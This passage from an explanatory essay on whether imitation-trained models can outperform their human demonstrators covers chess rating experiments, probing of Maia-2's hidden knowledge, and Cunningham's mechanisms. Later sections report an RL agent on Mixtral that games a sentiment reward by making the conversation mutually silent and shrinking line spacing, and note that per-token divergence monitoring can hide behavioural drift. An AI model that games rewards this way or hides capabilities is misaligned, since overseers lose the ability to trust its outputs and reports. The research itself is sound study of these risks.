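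The team rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings, and tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, where a model almost always plays its top choice, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures.

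Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The comparison is slightly inexact because the demonstrators were rated against people and the models against a program, but that difference can't easily explain a 450-point gap.

The temperature matters because, at temperature 1, a perfect imitator can't have a higher expected reward than its best demonstrator, since its expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards. This proof assumes that all the demonstrators respond to the same situations equally often.

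To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at temperature 0.001. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's top choice | Plays one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
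| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points per move. The temperature made little difference in most positions, but in a few it raised the chance of winning by more than five points. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonably and lose through occasional blunders.

### Why the demonstrators have to differ

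Majority voting explains how an imitator can improve even on demonstrators who usually choose badly. Suppose two players each play the best move 40% of the time, and the other 60% of the time one makes error A and the other makes error B. At a temperature close to 0, a model that imitates only one player always makes that player's error. A model that imitates both gives the best move a 40% probability and each error 30%, so at a temperature close to 0 it always plays the best move.

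This works only if the players make different errors. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. To support this, they took about 3,000 common positions from each set of games and measured the entropy of the moves people had played. The entropy was highest in the set capped at 1000 and lowest in the set capped at 1500.

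That evidence fits the explanation but is limited. It comes from three sets of games, and the common positions are mostly from the beginnings and ends of games, not the complicated middle. The other two models both stopped at about 1500, so 1500 may simply be near the limit for a network of this size that is never shown the board.

A later chess model suggests that the network itself can limit playing strength. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a model with 210 million parameters on games between players rated at least 1800. The model reached a rating of 1837 against a weakened Stockfish when it always played its top choice. Further training on games by players rated 2200 or higher raised this to only 1890. These ratings aren't on the Lichess scale, so they don't show whether the model played better than its demonstrators.

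In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts as demonstrators, which let them control the demonstrators' errors. They created a large set of facts about fictional entities and had the experts write paragraphs about those entities. Each expert had a 20% chance of knowing any given fact and otherwise believed a random falsehood. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the paragraphs. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1.

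Abreu and colleagues point out that real people's errors are rarely this independent, because non-experts often share the same misconceptions. Some evidence also comes from ordinary language, where Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on reading-comprehension questions. That test doesn't show whether the models did better than the people who wrote their training text.

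### Imitating weak players without losing strong play

A chess model can also imitate weak players while keeping the knowledge it would need to play better. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts human players' moves at 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The user sets the level, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

The team selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill level but finds the best move at higher ones. They checked whether the model's internal activity still encoded facts about the position, such as a threat to a particular piece. Simple classifiers identified 172 such concepts from this activity with about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept the accuracy hardly changed with skill level.

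Next, they retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters. At the lowest levels, Maia-2 had found the best move in 14.4% of the selected positions. With the retrained layers, it found the best move in 82.8% of positions not used in the retraining. Each concept had its own final layer, which worked much less well on other concepts, so some of the gain came from specialized training. But amplifying internal features linked to a concept, without retraining Maia-2, also raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

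Maia-2 also learned from strong players, so these moves are within the range of its demonstrators as a whole, but they are outside the usual range of the weak players it was imitating at the time. Similarly, a tuned model that normally writes like its vetted demonstrators could produce outputs outside their usual range that it learned from the rest of the pretraining population.

### Gains that need no low temperature

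Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists five ways an imitator can outperform people. One is averaging out noise, as in the chess experiments. The other four are specialization, interpolation, different priors and tacit knowledge, and none of them requires a low sampling temperature.

A model can outperform each of the specialists it imitates because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If both write the same amount and devote 80% of it to their own field, a model that imitates them at temperature 1 is right 82% of the time in both fields (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). The proof that an imitator can't beat its best demonstrator at temperature 1 doesn't apply here, because the lawyer and the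 doctor don't answer the same questions equally often.

The effect reverses if people write mostly about things they don't understand. If the lawyer and the doctor each devote only 20% of their writing to their own field, the model is right 58% of the time, which is worse than either of them. Cunningham expects imitators to do badly on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most may know the least.

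Abreu and colleagues tested specialization with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects. The model probably always gave its most likely answer in this test, so part of the result may come from errors averaging out.

Interpolation lets a model answer a question that none of its demonstrators could. Cunningham gives an algebraic example, here with invented numbers. Two people both know that a + b + c = 10. One also knows that a − b + c = 4, and the other knows that a + b − c = 2. Neither can work out a − b − c, but a model that has learned from both can add 4 and 2, subtract 10, and get −4.

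Language models combine facts from different experts less reliably than algebra suggests. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, one simulated expert might know where a person works and another might know which city the employer is in, but no expert knows which city the person works in. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, while simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. Writing the original facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. It had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, so it mainly had trouble combining them.

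A model may also have different priors from people, so that it finds different patterns natural. Cunningham imagines a model trained on old astronomical records that picks up a cycle nobody had noticed. If asked where Venus will be next June, it would give the same mistaken answer as the astronomers it imitates. If instead given the opening of a log entry recording Venus's position in June, it might complete the entry correctly. Cunningham knew of no clear example in a real language model.

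Many people can recognize a good summary but would struggle to write one. They are using tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to explain it. A model that learns to predict their judgments can search for summaries they would like. In one study Cunningham cites, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he notes that the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the judges valued. As in preference training, the model optimizes a prediction of what people like, which goes beyond strict imitation.

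Noise reduction and specialization can make a model better on average than any one person, but on each question somebody may still do as well. According to Cunningham, an imitator needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to beat the best person on each question. In 2023 he found the evidence that models do this unclear, partly because many tests use human answers as the standard of correctness. Zhang and colleagues likewise do not consider their chess models evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond any human expert.

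These mechanisms matter most to the ceiling argument where it relies on what people are unable to do, such as planning a conquest of the world. If a model can combine what many specialists know, that part of the argument is weaker than the part that relies on what people are unwilling to do. Results on the two-step questions suggest that the tested models combined knowledge poorly unless they could write out their reasoning, but most current models can write it out.

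### A teacher that says nothing

Narrowing can also make a model behave worse than its demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues' paper on reinforcement learning accompanies its theorem about optimizers and imitators with an experiment on the base version of Mixtral. In a conversation transcript, one copy of Mixtral wrote a student's lines, and an agent built on Mixtral wrote a teacher's. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to get cheerful replies from the student. Another program scored how positive each finished student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

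Cohen and colleagues limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base model to either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. They built the limit into the network because an ordinary penalty on divergence had proved hard to tune. When the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing.

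With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student soon did the same. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Because empty replies are so short, many more of them fit into a conversation. To use invented figures, if an empty exchange took 8 tokens and a full one took 64, 256 tokens would hold 32 empty exchanges worth 16 points or 4 full ones worth at most 4 points. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which left room for more rewards.

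With 10 nats, the agent could not make the change in spacing or keep the student silent every time, but it still moved most of the way toward mutual silence. In both cases it used much of its budget on the first few replies. After that, silence used very little, because a model that has just seen several empty lines predicts another.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher named in each row.

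| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The teacher with the larger budget was therefore both more predictable and worse. The paper doesn't report entropy or any other measure of diversity, but transcripts in which one side says nothing leave little doubt that diversity was lower.

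Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent had left the range of human teachers as well as that of the base model's usual outputs. A limit of 10 nats still allows a behavior to become certain if the base model shows it in one conversation in 22,000, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. If the agent were also within 10 nats of real people, then in about one real conversation in 22,000 a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They find that implausible, so they conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from real people, and at most 10 from the base model that imitates them.

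This conclusion is a judgment, because nobody counted the silent teachers in Mixtral's training data. A base model may have learned from broken transcripts and empty forms on the web that an empty line can follow the word "Teacher". The 10-nat agent was also not always silent, so the figure of one in 22,000 is only a rough guide. The conclusion still seems likely, because a teacher who consistently responds to a student's apologies with silence would be very strange.

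When the team doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. But empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could therefore conclude that a model has stayed closer to its base model when its behavior has moved further away.

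Cohen and colleagues say the result does not directly confirm their theory, because both the base model and the training were too weak. The theory predicts that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward will be simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple anyway, and it happened to score well under this reward, so the experiment couldn't test that prediction. The experiment was also small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The team discarded one of the four because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

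### Single acts and steady policies

Taken one at a time, the acts of the chess models and the silent teacher are within the demonstrators' range. Weak players sometimes find the best move, and teachers sometimes ignore a message.

But a policy can be far outside the demonstrators' range even if each of its actions is ordinary. A player who finds the best move 40% of the time would play 40 best moves in a row about once in 8 × 10¹⁵ games. If every position were like the one in the first chess example, the model at a temperature close to 0 would do this in every game. No demonstrator plays like that, even though each of the model's moves is the one demonstrators choose most often.

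The same calculation applies to a human teacher who leaves one message in ten unanswered. If her silences were independent of each other, 20 in a row would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and making them certain would take 46 nats, more than twice the agent's larger budget. The agent could stay silent with fewer nats because each silence makes the next more likely in the base model.

The objection has more force when a single act does the harm. A low temperature raises only the probability of acts that were already common, so it won't make a one-in-a-million threat common, although training on a reward can. A system can also do serious harm through acts that are each defensible. An insurance adjuster may rightly deny one claim in ten. If a model trained on her letters denies every claim, she could have written any one of its letters, but hundreds of people with valid claims will go unpaid.

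Cohen and Hutter's version of the ceiling argument already accounts for this, since it requires an imitator to be hard to tell apart from a person. A single blank line wouldn't distinguish the silent teacher from a person, but anyone who read a few pages of its transcripts could tell the difference.
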